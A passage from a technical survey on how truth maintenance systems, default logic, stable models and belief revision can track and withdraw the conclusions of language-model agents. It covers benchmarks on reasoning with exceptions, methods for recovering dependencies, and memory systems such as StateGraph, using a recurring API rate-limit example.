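This is an odd loop because it contains an odd number of out-list links (here, one). In the example with the two pages, the agent could stop alternating by keeping either conclusion, but this loop has no stable conclusion to keep, so a harness that relabelled without a limit would never finish.

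The mistake is that the sanity check tests the agent's belief about the limit instead of the figure on the page. If the fact were "a page that gives a figure below 80 is discredited", the page would be discredited from the start, the default would not apply, and the theory would have one extension, with no belief about the limit. An odd loop is also harmless if something outside it settles one of the labels. For example, if the provider announces that the page is out of date, "discredited" stays IN and the limit is OUT.

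### Why normal theories always have an extension

A theory with only normal defaults always has an extension. You can build one by starting with the facts and adding a default's conclusion whenever its prerequisite is already believed and the conclusion is consistent with the set so far. In a normal default, the condition that must stay consistent with the set is the conclusion itself, so adding the conclusion cannot make the condition fail. Later additions cannot either, because each has to be consistent with everything already there. When no more conclusions can be added, the set is an extension.

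Normal theories are also semi-monotonic, meaning that if a developer adds another normal default, every old extension is contained in a new one. An agent can therefore apply one rule without first examining all the others, although it may still have to withdraw conclusions when it learns new facts.

Reiter originally claimed that all naturally occurring defaults were normal, but Reiter and Criscuolo found that this held only for rules considered one at a time. High-school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed, but it does not follow that dropouts are typically employed. The two rules, written as normal defaults, would still lead to the conclusion that any particular dropout is employed. An agent could make the same mistake by concluding that a beta endpoint has the standard limit because it is a public endpoint and public endpoints have that limit.

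Their repair is a semi-normal default, whose condition includes the conclusion plus an extra requirement, such as "employed and not a dropout". Including the conclusion in the condition would have prevented the self-defeating rule above, because "the page is not discredited and the limit is 60" contradicts the sanity check from the outset. But semi-normal theories can still lack an extension. Suppose page B warns that page A is out of date, page C warns about B, and A warns about C. The agent trusts each page unless it trusts the one that warns against it. If it trusts only A, it has no reason to distrust B, but if it trusts B, it can no longer trust A. Every other combination fails too. Two pages that warn about each other would produce two extensions.

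Reiter and Criscuolo therefore wanted to keep their rules "as normal as possible". Often an extra normal default is enough. If adults are typically not dropouts, the theory can add that as a default and make "adult and not a dropout" the prerequisite for assuming employment. The agent then draws no conclusion about a dropout's employment, and the theory is certain to have an extension.

### How default logic relates to truth maintenance

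The loops behave alike in default logic and a JTMS because they have nearly the same structure. Logic programming has a third version of this structure. It represents knowledge as "if" rules and assumes that anything it cannot derive does not hold. The table shows the cautious rule in all three.

| Part of the rule | JTMS | Default logic | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page gives 60 | In-list | Prerequisite | Ordinary condition |
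| Unless the page is discredited | "Discredited" on the out-list | Condition that the page is not discredited | "not discredited" |
| The limit is 60 | Node | Conclusion | Head of the rule |
| Acceptable result | Well-founded labelling | Extension | Stable model |

A stable model, like an extension, is a guess that the rules derive again when we assume it. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the test for a guess S. The test deletes every rule with a condition "not r" where r is in S, then deletes the remaining "not" conditions, which leaves an ordinary program without exceptions. S is a stable model if it is a minimal model of that program, meaning that S satisfies every rule and no smaller part of S does.

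For the self-defeating page, the guess that contains only "the page gives 60" leaves the rule in place, so the program derives the limit and then "discredited". The guess that contains all three claims deletes the rule, so the program derives neither the limit nor "discredited". Both guesses fail, as they do in default logic.

Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that the well-founded labellings of a JTMS correspond to the stable models of the matching logic program. *Computing the Extensions of Autoepistemic and Default Logics with a Truth Maintenance System* (Junker and Konolige, 1990) used a TMS to find the extensions of a default theory. Because of Elkan's result, a developer can check a JTMS network with a logic program solver such as Clingo or DLV. If the solver finds no stable model, relabelling cannot succeed. If it finds more than one, the agent will need a way to choose between them.

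The match is only partial. Extensions contain every logical consequence of their members, but a JTMS contains only the inferences the model has reported. If one of the facts is that the limit cannot be both 60 and 100, default logic uses it in every consistency check, whereas a JTMS needs a justification that connects the particular nodes. Default logic also has no equivalent of dependency-directed backtracking. If the facts contradict each other, the only extension contains every sentence, and the logic does not help the agent decide which fact to give up.

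### The cost of finding an extension

Checking each default against a whole set of beliefs takes a lot of computation in the worst case. *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) reports that Georg Gottlob determined the complexity for theories without variables in 1992. Deciding whether a theory has an extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as is deciding whether some extension contains a given claim. Deciding whether every extension contains it is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

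These classes sit one level above NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even if hard to find. In default logic, checking is hard too, because each consistency test may be as hard as an NP problem. Using only normal defaults guarantees an extension, but *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* shows that credulous and sceptical reasoning stay at the same level of complexity. Elkan showed that finding a JTMS labelling is NP-complete. This is easier because checking an out-list only requires looking up labels.

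The worst case is rarely the main concern for an agent. With ten defaults, there are at most 1,024 combinations to try. The bigger difficulty is testing consistency, which a program can do only between formal statements. If the rules are in ordinary English, the language model has to judge whether a new page counts as an exception, and its judgment may vary between calls.

### How well language models handle exceptions

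By 2024, models could reason fairly well with rules that allow exceptions, at least on short, isolated problems. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from that period on 20 patterns of reasoning with rules such as "birds fly". Each pattern had 20 ordinary examples and 20 matched ones with made-up words, and the models answered yes or no. On the 15 least disputed patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. Among models that had scored above 75%, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, partly because the models began to treat the rules as having no exceptions.

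Those high scores probably overstate some models' ability. "Yes" was the right answer for most of the patterns, and models that were good at accepting a reasonable inference tended to be bad at recognizing that it wasn't certain. When two defaults conflicted and the right response was to draw no conclusion, the Claude models scored above 80%, while versions of GPT-4 ranged from below chance to 100%.

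An agent has the harder task of revising a conclusion when an exception turns up later. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used 900 generated conversations about made-up things, such as "Kitylu", so that models could not rely on remembered facts. Each conversation began with some general rules and a hypothesis, then added one fact at a time. After each fact, the model assessed whether the hypothesis held. A third of the conversations dealt with default rules, and in these the model also labelled each new fact as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or making no difference. A program worked out the right answers from the structure of the rules.

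When a model already accepted the hypothesis, it was usually more accurate after a supporting fact than after a defeating one. The table shows this gap for the default-rule conversations. The last column shows how often a model kept its first answer even though the right answer had changed.

| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Kept its first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 2% |
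| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 3% |

GPT-5.1, run without extended reasoning, revised correctly after only 3.5% of defeating facts. GPT-5-mini did so after 20.3%, although it recognised 95.4% of them as weakening the hypothesis. However, it rarely kept its first answer for a whole conversation, so its failures on single turns were not evidence of a fixed belief. By contrast, the small models in the study by Park and colleagues gave up conclusions too readily after losing one reason. A model can overreact to a withdrawn reason and underreact to an exception, so developers should test for both.

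A truth maintenance system could close the gap between recognising an exception and acting on it. If the model flags a fact as defeating a rule, the system can withdraw the conclusion even if the model doesn't change its answer. But whether the model recognises the exception may depend on the order of the harness's questions. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order, so that models judged the effect of the new fact before answering, Gemma 4 31B's recognition of defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. Qwen3-32B's gap in accuracy grew from 67 to 82 points.

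*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,440 harder problems that combine many rules, exceptions and priorities. The problems are written in formal notation, and a separate program checks the answers. Of the 18 models tested, which did not include Claude or OpenAI's commercial GPT models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, getting 82.4% of problems completely right. The best models from the next two families were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 45.0% and Qwen3.5 27B at 39.3%.

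One task asks the model to identify where a conclusion's support fails and which claims defeat it. This is close to what an agent needs to do when a conclusion loses its support. Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 93.6% of the available partial credit on this task but got only 57.5% of the problems completely right. A nearly complete answer can still be bad for dependency tracking, since a single missing exception may leave a false conclusion in place.

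Accuracy also varied with how a problem ranked its chains of reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the problems that compared only the last rule in each chain and 71.8% of those that compared the weakest element anywhere in the chain. The two sets contained different problems, so the ranking method may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who ranks sources should probably have a program compare the chains.

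Training helps with some of this. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on fresh problems, using the checking program to supply the reward, and its score on unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks that require changing a set of rules to produce a given result, where its score rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On tasks that require analysing an existing set, its score rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. The model did not improve on Belief-R, a separate test of revising conclusions in ordinary language, and almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence required it.

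Ren and colleagues directly tested how well language models compute stable models. They gave 14 language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, 1,000 generated logic programs, each in formal notation and in English, and asked for one stable model of each. The average success rate was 23.2%, and it fell to 8.6% on programs based on classic puzzles and scheduling problems. It was 56.1% on programs without negation and 19.4% on the rest. Success dropped from 26% when a program had two stable models to 21% when it had three. DeepSeek-R1 reached 81.7% on the formal versions, and current language models would probably do better.

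An agent has little reason to find the extensions itself, because the solver that Ren and colleagues used to check the answers computes stable models exactly. The model can write the rules and pass them to the solver. But the solver will not detect an exception that the model forgot to write.

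## Finding what an agent's conclusions depend on

Classical truth maintenance systems received their justifications from the reasoner. A language model can return a conclusion without listing what it depends on, so a developer has to recover those dependencies before a truth maintenance system can use them.

Before language-model agents became common, software logs offered one way to find what a conclusion depended on. In *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020) computed ATMS-style environments from logs of what each program had produced and from which inputs. In their fictional example, three lines of evidence placed a cargo ship in the United States: its transponder signal, a shipping news story and a Twitter post. When a user switched off the transponder data, the conclusion still held. When the user also switched off the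 software that recognises names in text, the conclusion no longer held, because that software had processed both the news story and the post. Friedman and colleagues warned that the results could mislead unless every program logged its steps soundly, completely and at the right level of detail. They also treated each program as a single step, so the logs did not cover the reasoning inside it.

A conclusion can depend on a claim in two senses. The claim may have caused the model to reach the conclusion, or it may help justify the conclusion. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) calls these contributive and corroborative attribution.

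A truth maintenance system mainly needs a record of the premises that support a conclusion, whether or not they caused the agent to reach it. Suppose the agent splits its batch out of general caution but cites the documentation's limit of 60. The citation misstates the cause, but the limit does justify the split for a standard account, so the system can withdraw the conclusion if the documentation proves wrong. Unstated premises do more harm, because if the agent never mentions that the account is standard, the system can't react when it turns out to be enterprise. Evidence about causes is still useful, mostly because it can expose unstated premises.

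### Four sources of links

A developer can look for what a conclusion depends on in the log of tool calls, the model's stated reasons, the wording of saved claims, or the answers to counterfactual questions such as "Would this still hold without that?"

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Rate-limit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call trace | What the agent read before it reached a conclusion | Recall, unstated assumptions and options the agent never looked up | Has the documentation page, but not the recalled 100 or the account type |
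| Stated reasons | Premises the model names, including recalled ones | Influences the model leaves out | Likely to include the limit of 60, less likely to include the account type |
| Links inferred from text | Connections between notes saved at different times | Dependencies between notes with no words in common | May also link the batch to an irrelevant note about the same API |
| Counterfactual questions | Whether a conclusion survives the loss of a claim | Claims nobody asks about, and claims that have a backup | Reveals that the account type matters, once somebody asks |

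### Tool-call traces

Traces take little extra work to collect because most harnesses already log tool calls. But a trace shows only what information the agent had, which may concern the wrong thing. In an example from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent that looks up charge C1 has no evidence for refunding charge C2, even if the two amounts match. Similarly, the rate-limit agent would have no evidence for its conclusion if it had read the limit for another of the provider's products.

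Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, tested how well traces work when facts change. Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, planned 120 simulated workflows in procurement, scheduling and resource allocation. Each agent chose which records to fetch from a directory. A model then used the rules, the plan and the records the agent had read to list the fields each decision depended on. Almost every link it listed between a field and a decision was correct. It found 94.9% of the reference links for Luna and 82.4% for Sol, which had read fewer of the relevant records.

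After each of four updates, the harness used these links to select which parts of the plan to redo. Sol's plans were then completely correct 73.3% of the time, compared with 100% when it redid everything from the full facts. Luna's corresponding scores were 87.6% and 99.4%. Replacing the extracted links with the reference links raised the scores to 100% for Sol and 98.0% for Luna, so most of the loss came from the extraction.

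In a typical failure, an agent chose supplier A after checking only that A was eligible. The trace fully covered that decision, but when A later became ineligible, the record had no link to suppliers B and C, and the agent lacked the facts to choose between them. Retinraj then gave the extractor the directory of records, including those the agent had not read. On 60 new workflows, this brought Sol to 100%, but Luna reached only 84.8%. The savings were also small, at 4.0% of the cost of redoing everything for Sol and 1.4% for Luna.

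### Reasons the model states

Asking the model to list its reasons can reveal recalled facts that never appear in a trace, but the list may not match what drove the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how they combine.

Models often don't state every premise their conclusions depend on. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint in the prompt less than 20% of the time, though they are still more faithful than other models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites newer work suggesting that some omissions occur because the budget for written reasoning is limited, which makes the account incomplete but not unfaithful. The premise is missing from the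 record in both cases, but asking again may recover it if the account is only incomplete.

Reading the model's reasoning closely helps only to a point. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each written step mattered by generating 50 continuations from each point in a solution and counting how many reached the model's original answer. The importance of a step *a* after text *s* is

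A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the chance of reaching that answer from *s*, and Q is the chance once the model has added *a*. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing. The second led it to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Other language models, given only the text, could identify the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the measurements allowed. Training helped a lot when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one. Du and colleagues mostly studied mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to a frontier agent. A developer could still use the method on one, but would need many extra model calls.

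Uncertain answers deserve the most checking. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much answers depended on steps that did not logically support them. Answers that depended more on such steps tended to be more uncertain (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80), but were not consistently more likely to be wrong.

A developer can also ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) investigated what determines the model's reply to that question. Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question and then named their source. Before that last step, the researchers altered the models' cache, which stores the results of processing the earlier text. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed which source the models named.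 Replacing the cached question and answer with those from another run, where the question and answer had the same wording but the document was different, changed it in every eligible case.

The models were therefore using internal state left over from answering rather than rereading the document. This is mildly encouraging, but that state may record only that a supporting document was present. A model given "The capital of France is Paris" named the document as its source, even though the answer was already in its stored knowledge. A harness should probably prompt the model for its sources right after it answers, before compressing the history, because compression would force the model to process the exchange again, perhaps without the document.

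When recall and a document agree, the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference by comparing the internal states of nine open models with and without a document. They could tell documents that had probably been in the training data from newer ones with a score of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Measures based on how predictable the text was scored at most 0.60. But a model that saw a document in training may still take its answer from the copy it is given, so the method does not identify the source of a particular answer.

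### Counterfactual questions

A counterfactual question can test either sense of dependence. A developer can remove a claim and rerun the model to see whether the claim affected the answer. To test whether the claim supports the conclusion, the developer can ask a model whether the conclusion would still be justified without it.

Developers can rerun an agent to check the reasons it gives. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factor that a model called decisive and seeing whether its answer changes accordingly. Suppose an agent says it is splitting a batch of 90 requests because the limit is 60. The developer can change the limit on the page to 600 and rerun the agent. If that reason is accurate, the agent should now send all 90 requests at once.

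Removing text works poorly as a test when the model already knows what the text says. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a model that learned about a function in the pandas software library during training gives the same answer with or without the documentation passage about it. A removal test therefore scores the passage as irrelevant, even though it supports the answer. To measure this problem, they trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents, mixed passages from that set with unfamiliar ones, and tested whether four attribution methods could tell the two kinds apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

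A similar error occurs when either of two claims is enough to support the conclusion. If the recall and the cached page both give 100, removing either one leaves "the batch fits" in place, so testing one claim at a time wrongly suggests that the conclusion depends on neither. The developer has to remove both to see the dependence. With n claims there are 2ⁿ combinations, so it makes sense to start with claims that have the same content.

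### Entering recall as an assumption

The tool log doesn't show when an agent recalls a fact, so the harness needs a rule for detecting recall. A cautious rule is to treat any factual premise as recalled if no tool result or saved note supplies it. The harness then records the premise as an assumption the agent can give up, like the figure of 100 in the rate-limit record.

The best time to record a recalled figure is before the agent looks it up, because a page in the context window can change the model's answer. Afendulev and colleagues checked what their models knew by putting a neutral sentence where the document would go. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to build labelled examples by making only one source available at a time, either the context or the model's stored knowledge. More simply, an agent can state the limit it expects before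 it opens the documentation.

Each recalled claim needs its own assumption. If the agent used a single assumption, "what the model recalls is correct", one wrong figure would discredit everything else it had recalled. But some recalled claims also share an assumption. Suppose the agent recalls a standard limit of 100 and an enterprise limit of 200. Let R₁ and R₂ stand for trust in each figure, and N for "the provider has not changed its limits since the model's training". In ATMS terms, the labels of the standard and enterprise limits are {R₁, N} and {R₂, N}. If the agent finds an announcement that all the limits have changed, it can rule out N, and both figures lose their support even if the announcement doesn't give the new limits.

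The harness should also store the model version and the date with the claim. It can ask the model for the figure several times, but matching answers show only that the model recalls the figure consistently.

### StateGraph

The memory system StateGraph draws on all four sources. Wang, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (November 2026) to handle cases like the following. A user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent plans a review for 3pm. The user later mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts the agent's stored belief that the user is free, but the user hasn't mentioned the review.

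The system first revises the saved claims that the new information directly contradicts. It then looks for pairs of claims that may be linked, using six cues:

- They concern the same entity, event or task.
- The agent inferred one from the other in an earlier turn.
- A tool call used one as input and produced the other.
- The agent committed to a plan because of one of them.
- Both apply to the same limited period.
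- Words such as "because" or "so we can" connect them.

A language model identifies each link's direction and type. The type records whether one claim supports another, was used to derive it, or is a precondition for an action. The model then assesses whether the second claim would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the second claim would fail. It is weak if the first claim supports the second, but the second would either become uncertain or still hold on other evidence. If the second claim would be unaffected, the system discards the link.

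When a claim fails, the strength of each link and any surviving support determine what happens to the claims that depend on it:

| Link | Other support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | Stale, or marked for recomputation |
| Strict | Survives | Stays current on the other support |
| Weak | None | Uncertain |
| Weak | Survives | Stays current |
| Precondition of an action | None | The agent blocks or replans the action |

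A strict link can coexist with other support because the system decides whether a link is strict when it first records it, and more evidence may arrive later. Withdrawals spread only through strict links, so a weak link can cast doubt on one claim but not on a whole chain of claims.

In one test case, an agent had printed a courier label for 12 Elm Street, used the label's route to estimate delivery on Thursday, and queued an email announcing the arrival. The customer then changed the address to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph marked the label, the estimate and the email as stale, and kept an unrelated note about a gift message.

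Wang and colleagues wrote 50 such cases. In ten, nothing depends on the changed claim. The chain of dependencies has one step in 15 cases, two steps in 15 and three or more in ten. Seventeen of the 50 cases include traps, such as a conclusion that still has support after the claim changes. The search for candidate links found 62.5% of the true ones. The later check can only remove links, so it could not recover the other 37.5%. The final set of links had an F1 score of 61.7%, a measure that combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links found.

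StateGraph did better at identifying which conclusions to withdraw. The table gives F1 scores in percent. CUPMem is another memory system, which the team reimplemented for the comparison.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| CUPMem with StateGraph's propagation | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 71.5 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 64.3 |
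| Model given the full history | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 59.5 |

StateGraph missed over a third of the links but failed to withdraw only 10.8% of the conclusions it should have withdrawn. This is partly because a missed link does no harm if it leads to a conclusion that should be kept anyway. The system may also have found some of the conclusions to withdraw through links that were not in the answer key.

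The team then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Part removed | F1 for withdrawals | Sound conclusions wrongly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 5.2% |
| Counterfactual check | 65.9% | 19.0% |
| Check for other support | 68.2% | 21.0% |
| Graded revision rule | 62.8% | 25.0% |
| Propagation along chains | 45.6% | 7.0% |
| The whole graph, leaving a model to revise from the history | 46.7% | 29.0% |

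Without propagation, the score on the longest chains fell from 75.1% to 17.9%. The counterfactual check prevented most of the wrongful withdrawals that unfiltered links would have caused, and it accounted for about 2,500 of the 12,500 tokens StateGraph used per case. Revising from the history without a graph used 7,500 tokens, and CUPMem used 90,600.

These results are preliminary. The people who designed the system also wrote the cases, ran them on a single model (DeepSeek-v4-Flash) and did no significance tests. They lost the record of how many times they ran each configuration. With only 10 to 15 cases at each depth, the scores could change noticeably if a few cases had turned out differently. The same model proposes links, checks them and searches for other support, so it may repeat a mistake at every stage. Some errors may reflect unclear categories, because the human annotators agreed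 only moderately on the type of dependency (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

### The Transactional Research Ledger

StateGraph asks a model to look for other support each time a strict link fails. The Transactional Research Ledger, the part of *AutoResearch* that tracks evidence and claims, stores that information in advance. For each claim c, it keeps a family 𝒮(c) of support sets, each of which is enough to justify the claim if all its members hold. It also keeps required premises, R(c), and other dependencies, D(c), such as the version of a program that processed the data. A claim is live when

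(some set in 𝒮(c) has only live members) and (every member of R(c) and D(c) is live).

For the rate-limit agent, "the batch does not fit" has one support set, containing "the standard limit is 60" and "the account is standard". If the ledger stored these as two separate supporting links, the conclusion would still count as supported after either one was removed, even though it depends on both.

The ledger's developers compared it with a JTMS and an ATMS on 300 generated research projects. They withdrew pieces of evidence and checked which claims, decisions and statements each system marked as affected. The JTMS and the ATMS matched a separate reference program on all 3,600 withdrawals, and the ledger matched it on 3,551. Of the 49 differences, 25 involved statements that the ledger had already blocked, and 24 arose because the ledger stores only one relation between a piece of evidence and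 a claim. The support sets therefore behave almost exactly like the older systems, apart from features the ledger lacks, such as out-lists and nogoods. Because every program used the same links, these results do not show that the links were right.

### The damage from bad records

The developers also corrupted the links on purpose and counted how many invalid statements the ledger still let into a manuscript:

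| Corruption | True links recorded correctly | Invalid statements let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 5% of links dropped | 94.7% | 17.2% |
| 10% of links dropped | 90.2% | 24.2% |
| 40% of links dropped | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| All joint requirements stored as separate supports | 73.3% | 57.1% |
| 10% false links added | 100% | 23.4% |
| 30% false links added | 100% | 61.2% |

Dropping a few links does so much damage because many claims need several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose the agent records that the batch does not fit because the limit is 60, but omits the account type. The support set has one member and looks complete. When the agent learns that the account is enterprise, that member still holds, so the ledger keeps the conclusion and the agent splits the batch unnecessarily. The ledger also keeps anything that depends on the conclusion.

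If a conclusion needs k links and the agent records each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that the record is complete is 0.95ᵏ, or 86% for three links and 60% for ten. This is why *AutoResearch* also reports support-set coverage, the share of claims whose support is entirely correct. Dropping 5% of the links reduced coverage to 89.0%.

False links do a different kind of harm because the ledger treats each new supporting link as sufficient on its own. If the agent wrongly records a blog post as support for the limit of 60, it keeps that figure even after rejecting the documentation page.

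False links in Retinraj's system did not make Luna's plans less accurate, though they raised the average number of decisions it had to redo per update from 5.9 to 9.5. In this system, a link can only prompt a recheck and cannot keep a decision in place. Missing links were very harmful here too. With about 30% of the links deleted, neither model produced a completely correct plan. An agent that is unsure about a link should therefore record it as a reason to recheck the decision, not as alternative support for it.

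The ledger can't detect when dependencies are missing. In another test, the developers omitted anywhere from none to all of the true dependencies. The share of invalid claims that survived closely matched the share of omitted dependencies, but the ledger never reported a violation.

All these rates come from synthetic projects where the developers chose how many claims would need joint evidence. A different mix would give different rates, so 17.2% does not predict how a real agent would do. The developers also ran 13 real software corrections through the ledger, but they wrote the links for those themselves. They have not yet measured how completely a working agent would record its dependencies.

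Questions drafted for human annotators could also serve as prompts for an agent. The annotator first asks what would happen to a claim if a piece of evidence proved invalid, then decides whether that evidence is enough to support the claim by itself, enough only with other named evidence, or necessary regardless of what else supports the claim. Nobody has tested whether annotators would agree on the answers.

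## Deciding whether recall or retrieved evidence gives way

When the documentation page contradicts the recalled limit, backtracking leads to two assumptions, that the recalled figure is current and that the documentation is. One must be retracted, but the justifications alone don't determine which. Agents that search the web will meet this problem often. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 web paragraphs each. For 57.2% of the questions, the paragraphs explicitly contradicted one another.

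### Expansion, contraction and revision

The AGM theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows from it. No real agent could store such a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives Isaac Levi's reading, in which K is everything the agent is committed to, including consequences it has not worked out. If Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X, the three operations are:

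| Operation | Notation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | K + p | Cn(K ∪ {p}), which adds p and removes nothing |
| Contraction | K ÷ p | Removes p, and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows |
| Revision | K ∗ p | Adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent |

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose an agent believes the standard limit is 100 and retrieves evidence that it is 60. Because a limit has only one value, the agent also believes that the limit is not 60. Under AGM, it first gives up that belief, along with the figure of 100, and then adds 60. A JTMS works in the other order: it adds 60, briefly holds both figures, and then rejects one. AGM can't do this because its belief sets are logically closed. A contradiction implies every sentence, so a closed set with both figures would contain every sentence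 and no longer distinguish one belief from another. A program that stores a finite list of basic beliefs can use either order.

A revision should satisfy six basic postulates:

| Postulate | Condition | For an agent that takes in "the limit is 60" |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | It ends up believing 60 |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | It does not also believe 100 |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It gains only what 60 and its old beliefs imply |
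| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If nothing it believed ruled out 60, it gives up nothing |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the claim makes no difference |
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | It believes whatever follows from its new beliefs |

These six conditions are weaker than they look, because an agent could satisfy them all by discarding every old belief whenever a new one contradicted any of them. If such an agent learned that the limit is 60, it would forget its account settings and still count as rational under these conditions.

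### Entrenchment

To narrow the choice, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is how much the agent would lose in later reasoning by giving each one up. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because the agent can't give up q while keeping p.

Suppose the rate-limit agent believes that the standard limit is 60 requests a minute and that its account is standard. It read the limit in the documentation but never checked the account type. Another program sends 90 requests in a minute from the same account, and the provider accepts them all. If the provider enforces its limits, at least one of the two beliefs is false. The agent gives up the less entrenched one, presumably the account type. If they were equally entrenched, it would give up both.

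Gärdenfors ranked beliefs by explanatory power, so that a law of nature outranks a single observation. This is little help when recall and retrieved evidence give different figures for a rate limit. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, listed other grounds for ranking one belief above another: it may be more specific, more probable, more recent, of longer standing, or from a higher authority. Recency and long standing favor opposite beliefs, and most of the grounds leave some pairs of beliefs unranked. Doyle compared combining the grounds to combining voters' preferences, for which Arrow's theorem rules out any generally satisfactory method. A developer can set an order by hand, as with priorities among defaults, or try to convert the grounds into probabilities.

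### When the new claim should lose

Success is the most disputed of the six postulates, and for an agent that reads web pages it is plainly wrong. It obliges the agent to believe every page it opens. The damage grows when revisions follow one another. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed that if q contradicts p, then

(K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q.

With 60 as p and 100 as q, an agent that reads the documentation and then the cached page ends up with the same beliefs as if it had never opened the documentation. If it keeps alternating between the two sources, it reverses its conclusion every time, which violates none of these postulates.

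One remedy is for the agent to accept outright only the claim that "the documentation page gives 60". The JTMS record already stores this separately from the claim that "the limit is 60".

The other remedy is to drop Success. Logicians call the result non-prioritized revision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions:

| Method | Rule | Rate-limit case |
|---|---|---|
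| Semi-revision | Add the new claim, then restore consistency by dropping either it or the old beliefs | Drop the cached page's 100 if the documentation ranks higher |
| Screened revision | Reject anything that contradicts a protected core of beliefs | Reject a standard limit of 500 if the core puts standard limits below the enterprise limit of 200 |
| Credibility-limited revision | Accept only claims from a set marked as credible | Accept figures only from the provider's own site |
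| Selective revision | Accept part of the claim | From "100 since 2024", accept only that the limit was 100 in 2024 |

Somebody still has to supply the ranking, the core or the list of credible claims. What these methods add is permission to say no.

Sometimes recall and retrieved evidence differ because the world has changed, and each was correct at the time. Logicians use "revision" for taking in new information about an unchanged world and "update" for taking in a change to the world. In the standard example, an agent knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If it is told that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. But if it is told that a visitor has just put a book there, it should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may have been there already. Attaching a time to each belief helps the agent distinguish the two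 cases. For example, it can believe both that "the limit was 100 when the model was trained" and that "the limit is 60 today".

### Keeping reasons or keeping beliefs

Choosing which belief to give up raises an older dispute between foundations and coherence theories. Under foundations theories, an agent should believe something only if it has a satisfactory reason, and should drop the belief when the last reason fails. Under coherence theories, where a belief came from doesn't matter, and an agent should keep as many beliefs as it consistently can. Truth maintenance systems are the usual example of the foundations view, and AGM is the usual example of the coherence view.

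Gilbert Harman objected in 1986 that people do not keep track of their reasons as foundations theories require. In experiments, people rarely remembered why they believed something, and often went on believing it after the evidence for it had been discredited. Harman thought this partly reasonable, since one may keep a belief "in the absence of a special reason not to". Gärdenfors added in 1990 that keeping track of reasons takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a reason.

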